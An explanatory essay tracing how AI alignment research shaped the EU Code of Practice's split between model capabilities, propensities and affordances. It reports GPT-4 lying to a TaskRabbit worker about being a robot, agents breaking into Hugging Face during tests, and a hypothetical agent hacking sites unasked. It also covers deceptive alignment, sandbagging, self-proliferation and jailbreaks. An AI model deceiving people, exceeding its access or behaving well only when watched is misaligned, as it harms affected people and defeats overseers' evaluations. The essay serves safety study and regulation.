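# How AI alignment research shaped the EU's distinction between model capabilities, propensities and affordances

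## The three terms and the EU code that uses them

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It is for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Code was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its safety and security chapter covers harm on a very large scale and groups the possible sources of such harm under headings for capabilities, propensities and affordances.

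A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, whether or not it usually does it. A propensity is how strongly a model tends towards one behaviour over another that it could also show. An affordance is a resource or opportunity that someone gives a model for acting on the world, such as internet access, though the term covers much more in the Code.

AI safety researchers were already using these words in 2023, some of them in work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The words then appeared in UK government papers and international assessments before they reached the Code. This sequence and the similar vocabulary do not establish whether the drafters took the distinction from alignment research or, if they did, by what route.

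### A coding agent

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write programs, run them, read the results and try again. Suppose one such agent can write attack code, meaning a program that exploits a flaw in somebody else's software to break in. It sometimes writes and runs such code unasked, when a break-in is the quickest way to finish a job, and its operator has connected it to the internet. This agent can do damage in ordinary use, with no criminal involved. For example, if a user asked for a table of prices from a website that requires a password, the agent could break into the site to get it.

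If the agent lacked only the capability, it would still have its connection and attempt the break-in, but its attack code would not work, and the website's owner would find some failed requests in a log. The danger would be small for now, but would return if a later version had the same tendency and better programming skills.

If the agent instead has the capability but lacks the propensity, it could break in but reports that the page needs a password. Accidents of the first kind become rare, but misuse remains possible because a criminal can ask for the attack code outright. Complying with such a request is also a propensity, and developers train models to refuse. Some users still find wordings that get past the refusal, which lets them use the model's skills and its network connection.

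If an agent has both the capability and the propensity but no internet connection, it still writes working attack code unasked, and the harm stops at the isolated machine unless a person carries the code out or the isolation has a flaw. Such a flaw matters because an agent that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at breaking out of one. This stopped being hypothetical in 2026. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), hundreds of autonomous agents running on OpenAI models joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing them, and Anthropic reported similar events during its own tests. The three factors are therefore separate in definition but less so in practice, because an agent with enough capability can obtain an affordance that nobody granted it.

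The number of runs also matters. An agent that attacks unasked in one run out of a thousand has a weak propensity to attack, and a tester who watches fifty runs will probably see no attacks. If the operator has the computing power to run the agent a million times a day, the same rate produces about a thousand attacks daily.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test from which people try to learn what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has. The glossary of the Code is little help here, as it defines the term only as a technique for assessing systemic risk. The examples in the body of the text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, are more informative. They include:

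- benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score;
- red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- human uplift studies, which typically compare how well people do a task with and without help from the model;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it.

To test the coding agent's capability, testers might set up a server with a known flaw, switch off the agent's refusals as far as they can, instruct it to break in, and count the successes. Researchers call this a dangerous capability evaluation. A success shows that the capability exists, but a failure shows much less, because better instructions, further training or an extra tool might have produced a success. Using such methods to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the quality of a capability result depends on how well it is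 done.

To test propensity, the testers instead give the agent a legitimate task in which a break-in is available as a shortcut, do not mention the shortcut, and count how often the agent takes it. This is called an alignment evaluation, or propensity evaluation. The resulting rate depends heavily on which situations the testers thought of. It can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a possibility that the Code lists among the sources of risk.

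Affordances are often easier to establish, since an engineer can look up whether an agent has a network connection and how much computing power it may use. But they affect the results of the other tests. An agent that fails to break into the server from memory may succeed once it can search the web for a description of the flaw. A capability score therefore applies to a model with the tools it had during the test, and a score from a test with few or no tools may understate what the model can do in a product.

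### The Code and the AI Act

The AI Act is binding law. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) called the Act "relatively vague" on how companies should carry out such duties, and the Code is meant to supply the detail.

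The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the string of businesses that build on a model. Capability is the only one of the three terms that appears in this definition, but the word "sources" in Article 55 allowed the drafters to include propensities and affordances.

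The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers whose models fall under this part of the Act. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and in July 2025 they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. In the statement accompanying the chapter, they also warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or find another measure.

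The chapter also applies only to providers of models, not to providers of AI systems, which are the finished products that contain a model. The coding agent above is a system because it combines a model with the software that lets it act. A strict reading would therefore exclude affordances such as the agent's internet connection. The drafters avoided this by adding a principle that signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the system architecture, other software the model may be built into, and the computing resources available when it runs.

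An appendix in the chapter on the sources of systemic risk has one list for capabilities, one for propensities, and one for affordances and "other systemic risk sources". The commitments also use the three words, especially Measure 3.2, under which signatories evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects".

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet their obligations under the Act either way. The Commission says the Code creates no new obligations and is one way of meeting the existing ones. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission has said it will focus on monitoring their adherence. Under Article 55, companies that neither adhere to the Code nor comply with a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Act presumes conformity only for companies that comply with harmonised standards,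 so CSET overstates the advantage of signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity". Signatories have an accepted method of demonstrating compliance, but the Commission can still find that they fell short.

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). The Commission also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories. Meta announced that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

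The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, started enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand, for example, information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

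Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists that formal investigations were also possible.

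It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised. Article 55 supports coverage because it extends to risks that stem from "the development" of a model. It is less clear whether this includes a model that no company has yet placed on the EU market.

### Evidence that one document drew on another

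An explicit citation is the most direct evidence of borrowing. It shows that the writers knew the earlier document and thought it relevant, though they may have added it afterwards to support an idea they already had. In the Safety and Security chapter, the drafters cite a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They cite no source for capabilities, propensities and affordances, but this is only weak evidence against borrowing, because regulatory texts seldom cite sources for their concepts.

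Shared authors or reviewers are also evidence, because people can carry a term from one document to another. They show that somebody who knew the term was in a position to propose it, but not who proposed it or whether anybody had to. By the European Commission's count, over 1,400 people took part in drafting the Code and sent in over 1,600 written submissions, so almost any well-known safety paper could be expected to have at least one author among them. An author among the thirteen experts who led the work would be stronger evidence.

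Shared wording is the easiest evidence of influence to find and to overrate. "Capability" is an everyday word in computing, so two groups of writers could choose it independently. "Affordance" is rare outside psychology and design, so its appearance in a regulatory text needs some explanation. A longer match, such as a list with the same unusual items in the same order, is stronger evidence. But even a close match doesn't show whether the wording came from one of the two documents or from a third. In a small field where researchers read each other's drafts, the common source may even be a conversation that nobody wrote down.

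The case for borrowing is strongest where these kinds of evidence coincide, as when a rare phrase recurs in a text whose lead author had used it before. Dates cannot prove influence, but they can exclude it. The relevant documents appeared in this order:

- **May 2023:** *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other organisations
- **Late 2023:** a framework for AI regulation and auditing from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models
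- **October 2023 to February 2024:** UK government papers around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK AI Safety Institute's account of its approach to evaluations
- **May 2024:** the interim version of the International AI Safety Report
- **June 2024:** the AI Act
- **November 2024 to March 2025:** three public drafts of the Code
- **January 2025:** the first full International AI Safety Report
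- **July 2025:** the final Code
- **February 2026:** the second International AI Safety Report, too late to have influenced the Code, though the Code may have influenced it

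## The 2023 paper that separated dangerous capabilities from alignment

By early 2023, AI developers were testing their models for racial and gender bias, untruthful answers, toxic language and recitation of copyrighted text. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for harm on a much larger scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or a war between states. The 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and several universities and policy institutes. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were later among the thirteen experts who led the Code's drafting.

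"Model evaluation for extreme risks" cited the draft AI Act's list of "high-risk" applications as an example of rules that focus on the setting in which people use a system. It argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could do harm even in a setting that looks safe, and called for tools to assess both the model and the setting. The final Act has rules for models as well as for uses, but legislators could have arrived at this without reading the paper.

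### Two questions and two lists

The paper describes dangerous capability evaluations, which test to what extent a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test to what extent it has the propensity to do so. Two of the Code's three terms, capability and propensity, were therefore in use with much the same meanings two years before the Code.

The authors wanted both kinds of test because they saw two ways in which a capable model could do extreme harm. In misuse, a person uses the model's capabilities to hurt others. In misalignment, the model applies them harmfully although nobody asked it to. They named nine dangerous capabilities and said that the list was incomplete:

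- **Cyber-offense:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, evading detection, and planting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant
- **Deception:** making up believable lies, predicting their effect, and keeping track of what to withhold
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing people's beliefs and getting them to do things they would not otherwise do
- **Political strategy:** the planning and social understanding that an actor needs to gain and use political influence
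- **Weapons acquisition:** getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones, for example with usable instructions for a bioweapon
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many steps and adapting them when something unexpected happens
- **AI development:** building new AI systems, including dangerous ones, or making the people who build them much more productive
- **Situational awareness:** telling training, testing and real use apart, and knowing facts about itself such as who trained it and where its servers are
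- **Self-proliferation:** breaking out of its local environment, copying out its own code and weights, earning money, and renting computers on which to run many other AI systems

Every item on the list describes a skill. The authors expected the worst scenarios to combine several skills, and noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system could sometimes supply one that the model lacked. They left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet, although these could contribute to the same harms.

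For alignment evaluations, they proposed looking at five behaviours. Testers should find out whether the model:

- pursues long-term goals in the real world that differ from those its developer or user gave it;
- seeks power;
- resists shutdown;
- can be induced to collude with other AI systems against human interests;
- resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

Resistance to malicious users is the only behaviour here that a developer would want to see. Because it is included, alignment in the paper's sense also covers how a model responds to misuse.

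The two categories overlap in the case of agency, meaning how far a system pursues goals. Shevlane and colleagues treated it partly as a capability, since a model may be unable to pursue a goal effectively. But a model that is more goal-directed than its developer intended has an alignment problem, so testers need to assess agency in terms of both capability and alignment.

### Why capability comes first

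"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Because of that assumption, developers do not consider the model's propensities at this first step. A coding agent that could break into a country's power grid would count as highly dangerous even if nobody had measured how often it attacks systems without being asked. Its propensities would matter at the next step, when the developer decides whether to release it. For release, the paper required very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model would behave as intended.

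This order makes sense because a capability is easier to demonstrate than alignment. One successful break-in proves that an agent can break in, but even a thousand well-behaved runs don't show what it would do in an untested situation. The paper describes comprehensive alignment evaluations as likely to be the hardest kind to build. It gives the example of a model that says it does not object to being switched off, which is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent this.

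Another reason is that good tendencies are easier to remove than capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that anyone who obtains or modifies a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. The model may then lose its refusals but can still do everything it could do before.

The heuristic is less reliable in the other direction, because a model can fail a test for a capability it has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some tasks when they prompted it to write out its reasoning. Shevlane and colleagues therefore asked for thorough efforts to elicit capabilities, while warning that the same techniques could help criminals.

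The heuristic also becomes less useful as models improve. It separates dangerous models from the rest only while some models lack the relevant capabilities. Once all the leading models have them, they all count as highly dangerous. A developer who wants to release one then has to justify the release by pointing to controls and the model's propensities.

The authors suggested relying more on alignment results for one purpose, sharing information between companies. Sharing detailed capability scores would show competitors how good a company's next models were, which might push them to hurry. Under the authors' example policy, companies would report important alignment problems promptly, but would report capabilities before release only when a model passed certain high thresholds.

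### Models that behave well only during tests

Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model with situational awareness, which they list as a dangerous capability, could deliberately behave well during testing. Alignment researchers call this problem deceptive alignment. A gain in this one capability can therefore invalidate measurements of every propensity.

The paper proposed several partial remedies. Testers can cover many more situations, including by using AI systems to write the tests. They can also set up honeypots, which are staged situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Researchers can examine a model's weights and internal activity for signs that its outputs misreport what it knows. This method does not depend on the model behaving naturally.

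Heavy use of the tests could make the problem worse. If developers train a model on the tests themselves, it may learn to pass without becoming safer, and the paper compares doing this on purpose to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Even developers who avoid this will tend to drop training methods whose models fail, so over the long run they may select methods that produce models good at appearing aligned.

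### Exclusions and deployment variables

The paper leaves out two kinds of risk. It excludes structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because the authors thought testing a model would reveal less about them. It also excludes harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness already addressed it. A coding agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake would fall outside the paper's scope, even if the damage was severe.

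The paper covers a model's operating conditions mainly in an appendix, which lists nine variables a developer can adjust after seeing evaluation results. Three concern what the system can access and do: its tools (such as web browsing, code execution or control of robots), its autonomy (including how long a chain of actions it may take), and whether it can plan across its conversations with many users. Four concern use and oversight: how many people use the system, which uses the developer prohibits, how much of the model users can access, and how closely the provider monitors outputs. The last two are whether the developer offers one general model or several narrow ones, and whether it releases a smaller model or tries to train dangerous capabilities away.

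Tools such as internet access are affordances in the sense Apollo Research used later in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues treated these tools as settings for reducing the risk of a model that testers had already assessed, rather than as a third category beside capability and alignment, although they also recommended testing models with and without them. They acknowledged that adjusting the settings might not be enough, since a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risks even in a restricted deployment. Testers also could not know every tool a model would eventually have, because it might later use other models that did not yet exist.

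### The ARC Evals test of GPT-4

By then, ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities before their wider release. The team, which later became an independent organisation called METR, reported on this work on 17 March 2023 in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*.

The team wanted to know whether a model could copy itself to another server and earn the money to keep running there. In Asterisk's interview *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an evaluator described the threshold as whether the model could plausibly replicate itself autonomously, "assuming no human resistance". This assumption makes the threshold easier to reach, since in reality a hosting company might notice the copy and delete it. It is a cautious assumption, like the heuristic's assumption of misuse or misalignment.

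The evaluators connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They examined whether this agent, given a cloud server and a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The versions they tested were ineffective at these tasks. But the experiments were preliminary and the team had not fine-tuned the model for them, so the result is little evidence of what better elicitation might have achieved.

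In a well-known episode from the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

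This one success is enough to show that GPT-4 was capable of deceiving a person. It is much weaker evidence of a propensity to deceive, because the evaluators had given the model its task and a single episode does not show how often the model would deceive people. Shevlane and colleagues cited it instead as an example of how a test can expose outsiders to harm.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described a more systematic version of the test in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The four agents they built from GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. They warned that these tests could not rule out the capability in the next generation of models.

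Later testers broke self-replication into smaller parts. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, describes *RepliBench* as a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, including passing identity checks, obtaining computing power, evading detection and launching successor agents. The site cites Shevlane and colleagues for its definition of self-proliferation. Its RepliBench entry lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and is marked as not updated for 13 months.

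A score of 68% on separate tasks does not mean the model could replicate itself 68% of the time. If replication took five steps in a row and the model had an independent 68% chance at each, it would complete all five about 15% of the time, though a real agent could retry failed steps. The score is also too old to describe the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable.

### Earlier sources of the distinction

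The ARC test came first, so the paper did not originate the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities. The two projects also had people in common. Paul Christiano of ARC co-wrote both the paper and the report by Kinniment and colleagues, and Shevlane and colleagues thanked Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, for comments and discussions.

The 2023 paper cites earlier research for every alignment behaviour on its list, so the borrowing is explicit. For resistance to shutdown, it cites two 2016 works on machines that people can safely switch off, one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the other by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. For power-seeking, it cites mathematical work from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. For unwanted long-term goals and collusion, it cites a 2022 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on the alignment problem in deep learning.

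It is harder to say who first paired the two kinds of test. The paper's acknowledgements name Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who also divided evaluations into tests of capabilities and tests of alignment. They also mention an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations, both in February 2023. The distinction may have developed in these conversations, in which case there may be no single document to credit.

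### Capability thresholds in company policies

Within a year of the paper, three companies whose employees had co-written it published policies based on capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which a company requires itself to have stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 2023 policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's first framework on 17 May 2024. The entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework's critical capability levels under autonomy, biosecurity,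 cybersecurity and machine learning research.

The early rules resemble the heuristic. Anthropic's pre-2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the existing thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stricter safeguards were ready. Neither condition concerned what the model tended to do. OpenAI's first framework also included little about this. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes a single "extremely frustrating sentence on alignment".

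This resemblance and the shared staff make it plausible that the paper influenced the companies. But they could also have taken the idea from ARC. Its evaluator argued in the Asterisk interview that labs should scale up beyond GPT-4 only if careful tests had found a model to be below the threshold, or if they could disclose another argument for its safety. GovAI writes that company frameworks like these became a foundation for regulation, including the EU AI Act. If so, the capability-first approach could have reached the Code through the companies as well as researchers.

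Propensity matters more in the current policies, usually after a model has reached a capability threshold. Google still builds its framework "primarily around capability thresholds" and considers a model's risk acceptable if it reaches none of them, because such a model should be unable to contribute substantially to serious harm. This goes further than Shevlane and colleagues, who called capable models dangerous but did not claim that less capable models were safe.

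One of Google's thresholds covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to get around basic oversight. A model that reaches it may still be acceptable if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Possible safeguards include "limiting affordances". Google also considers the "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" of its models when it identifies risks. The Code lists the same three terms in the same order, but Google's document dates from April 2026 and Google has signed the Code, so it may well have taken the wording from there.

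Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for "capability or usage". The threshold for misaligned AI also assumes the bad tendency, since it applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage if something directed them towards it. Anthropic recommends that developers then argue that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument may rest mostly on what the models cannot do. As this becomes harder to maintain, Anthropic expects developers to rely on some combination of restricted access, monitoring, capability tests and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

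Anthropic had already gone through this sequence under the previous version of its policy. In February 2026, it explained that once a model crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it had to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. Under the current version, Anthropic must describe its systems' capabilities and propensities in regular risk reports. The company no longer promises to keep risk low regardless of what competitors do, and it presents the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

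OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To check whether a model has reached one, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, so that a propensity to refuse does not hide a dangerous capability. It treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI is still researching two further areas that it defines partly by propensity. One is sandbagging, the "ability and propensity" to perform differently in a test than in real conditions, and the other is undermining safeguards. Sandbagging may hide a model's capabilities as well as its propensities, so a capability-first policy depends on detecting it.

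OpenAI also treats self-replication, which ARC tested in 2023, only as a research category, and the current Google and Anthropic policies have no separate threshold for it. OpenAI's definition covers replication whether the model is instructed to do it or does it on its own initiative, so it does not separate ability from inclination.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. But on 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the possible threshold crossing and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that it was strengthening its work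 on monitoring, alignment and containment. The new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

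## Apollo Research's framework and the idea of affordances

Shevlane and colleagues treated a model's tools and internet access as settings that a developer could adjust after testing. About six months later, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, put these settings in their own category, "available affordances", alongside capabilities and propensities. All eight authors worked at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models. The paper defines all three of the Code's terms and appeared about twenty months before the final Code.

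Sharkey and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the term "alignment evaluations" and name it first among the works they build on. Their acknowledgements thank Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the earlier paper and was later one of the thirteen experts leading the drafting of the Code. He therefore knew the framework before drafting began, although this does not show that he brought its vocabulary to the Code.

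Apollo Research's page for *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) dates its publication to 8 November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had referred to "greater affordances, for example, tool use or internet access" twelve days earlier. British officials cannot have taken the word from the published framework, though they may have seen a draft or picked it up from the same circle of researchers. A preprint of the framework (2024) appeared in January without peer review, and its date makes the paper look more recent than it is.

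The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. For example, a flat, rigid surface offers an animal of the right size a place to stand. Sharkey and colleagues cite no source for the word, so it is unclear whether they took it from Gibson, from designers who had borrowed it from him, or from other AI researchers.

### Three kinds of capability

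The framework traces harm back through its causes. An AI system's effects on the world depend on its behaviours, meaning its actual actions and outputs and the contexts in which they occur. Its behaviours depend on its affordances, capabilities and propensities, which in turn depend on how its developer trained, secured and released it.

A system's available affordances are its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world". Its propensity is its tendency to express one behaviour over another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate propensity with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model that usually declined requests for harmful or discriminatory content. Users could still get such content with the right wording, so the model was capable of producing it but had a propensity not to.

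What a system could do depends on its circumstances, and the paper therefore distinguishes three kinds of capability:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, saved on a disk but not running, still has the absolute capability to chat.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot cannot chat in this sense until somebody loads it and runs it.
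- **Reachable capabilities** also include what the system could do with affordances it could get hold of from its present position. A system such as GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it could find a calculator there. The addition is then a reachable capability, though not yet a contextual one.

The paper defines these capabilities in words, but they can also be written as sets. Let B(A) be the set of behaviours a system could show with affordances A. Its contextual capabilities are B(A) for the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities combine B(A) for its current affordances and for every set of affordances it could get to from there. Its absolute capabilities combine B(A) for every conceivable set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are therefore a subset of reachable ones, and reachable ones a subset of absolute ones.

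These definitions apply to AI systems, not only to models. The paper defines a system as the model together with its standing instructions and any database from which it retrieves text. It uses this wider unit because such additions can change what a model can do. For example, a model without hacking skills may gain some if its instructions contain the manual for a piece of hacking software, and tests of the model alone would miss them.

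### What internet access changes

Suppose a developer has not yet connected a system like the one in the arithmetic example to the internet. Browsing the web and adding six-digit numbers with an online calculator are both among its absolute capabilities, because it could do them if it had a connection. Neither is a contextual capability, and neither is reachable if the system cannot get a connection.

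Once the developer connects the system to the internet, it can browse immediately, so browsing becomes a contextual capability. It can also open a calculator page, so the addition becomes reachable, and then contextual once the page is open. The system's absolute capabilities don't change, because they already included everything it could do with a connection.

This last step is true by definition, but it is useful for explaining how a test result can go out of date even though nobody has retrained the model.

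Training, by contrast, can greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities while barely changing its contextual and reachable capabilities. This is because a language model being trained on a fixed collection of text can only predict that text. It can therefore gain dangerous absolute capabilities before it has any opportunity to do harm.

The boundary between affordances and capabilities is less clear for systems that learn from what they read. Sharkey and colleagues say that changing a system's affordances does not change its absolute capabilities, but that changing its prompt does, because the system can learn from the prompt. An agent that opens a hacking manual on the web adds the manual's text to its own input. If that text counts as a new prompt, internet access has changed the agent's absolute capabilities, which contradicts the first claim. If it doesn't, the same manual changes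 the agent's absolute capabilities when a developer supplies it, but only its contextual capabilities when the agent finds it. Sharkey and colleagues do not say which reading is right.

Apollo Research described absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions and recommended more auditing as either increases. But it expected the two to rise together in very capable systems. Such systems are more attractive to thieves, and a stolen copy may run without any of the original restrictions. Very capable systems may also be better at copying themselves to outside computers. Even a system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal might persuade them to give it internet access. Its contextual capabilities would be small but its reachable capabilities dangerously large, so a test of contextual capabilities alone would be poor grounds for calling it safe.

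### The four determinants of affordances

According to Sharkey and colleagues, the following factors determine which affordances a system has:

- **Extent of distribution:** how many people the system interacts with and how far others have built it into their own systems. Public release and open-sourcing increase this, as do theft and leaks.
- **Actuators, interfaces and scaffolding:** the means by which outputs take effect, such as robot arms, web browsers and programs that run code. Scaffolding is software that passes one model's outputs to further models or back to the same one, for instance to turn a chatbot into an agent.
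- **Online or offline training:** whether the system interacts with an environment while it learns. Training a chatbot on live conversations gives it a chance to affect people before its official release.
- **Guardrails:** restrictions on inputs, outputs or actions. A filter might block sexually explicit images, or an agent might need a person's permission to go online, spend money, run code or start new copies of itself.

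This list makes "affordance" a much broader term than "tool". It also separates safeguards that look the same to a user. The paper attributes GPT-3.5's trained refusals to a propensity, whereas a separate filter that blocks the same requests limits the system's affordances. The distinction matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter but has to find a way around the trained refusals.

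Two of the factors, how many people use a system and which tools it has, overlap with the deployment variables that Shevlane and colleagues had listed. But Sharkey and colleagues placed less weight on the moment of deployment, arguing that the distinction between training and deployment matters only because a system usually gains affordances when it is deployed. A system in online training can already have dangerous affordances, and one that a company releases to ten trusted testers may have very few.

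They therefore recommended auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances, including changes to distribution, training mode, tools, scaffolding and guardrails. Each audit would consist of a risk assessment, scenario planning and model evaluations. Developers would release a system in stages, and auditors would approve each stage before the next group of users got access. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), published five days after the framework, applies the same rule to internal deployment as well as public release. Deployment audits would look for excessive affordances that a developer grants on purpose, and security audits would look for those it grants by accident.

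The recommendation sets no minimum size for the changes that need an audit. Read literally, it covers a new plug-in for a harmless chatbot as well as the open-sourcing of a model that can help build bioweapons, although the authors wanted auditing to be proportionate to capabilities and affordances. They put safety ahead of cost and political viability and called the paper a menu of options, so they did not try to define which changes would be too small to audit. They also left open who should do the auditing, though they favoured using both external and internal auditors. Apollo intended to work as an external auditor, so it had a commercial interest in the answer.

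### Why a clean record proves little

Sharkey and colleagues thought dangerous capability evaluations would probably be easier than alignment evaluations. Testers can demonstrate a capability by finding one setting in which the system shows it, but to establish a propensity they have to find out what the system does in all settings, or at least in a representative sample. The number of possible settings is very large.

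Suppose testers give a coding agent 300 legitimate tasks in which it could take a shortcut by breaking into a server, and it never does. If it breaks in with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no break-ins is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so an agent that breaks in on average once every hundred runs would pass the whole test about one time in twenty. The testers can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

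If a test produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of runs. Three thousand runs without a failure would lower that limit to 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs.

Even this limit holds only for settings like those in the test. If all 300 runs use the same task, they provide good evidence about that task and very little about others. A new model has no record of real use from which testers could draw tasks at random. The sample is also unrepresentative if the model can tell it is being tested. In March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised alignment evaluations.

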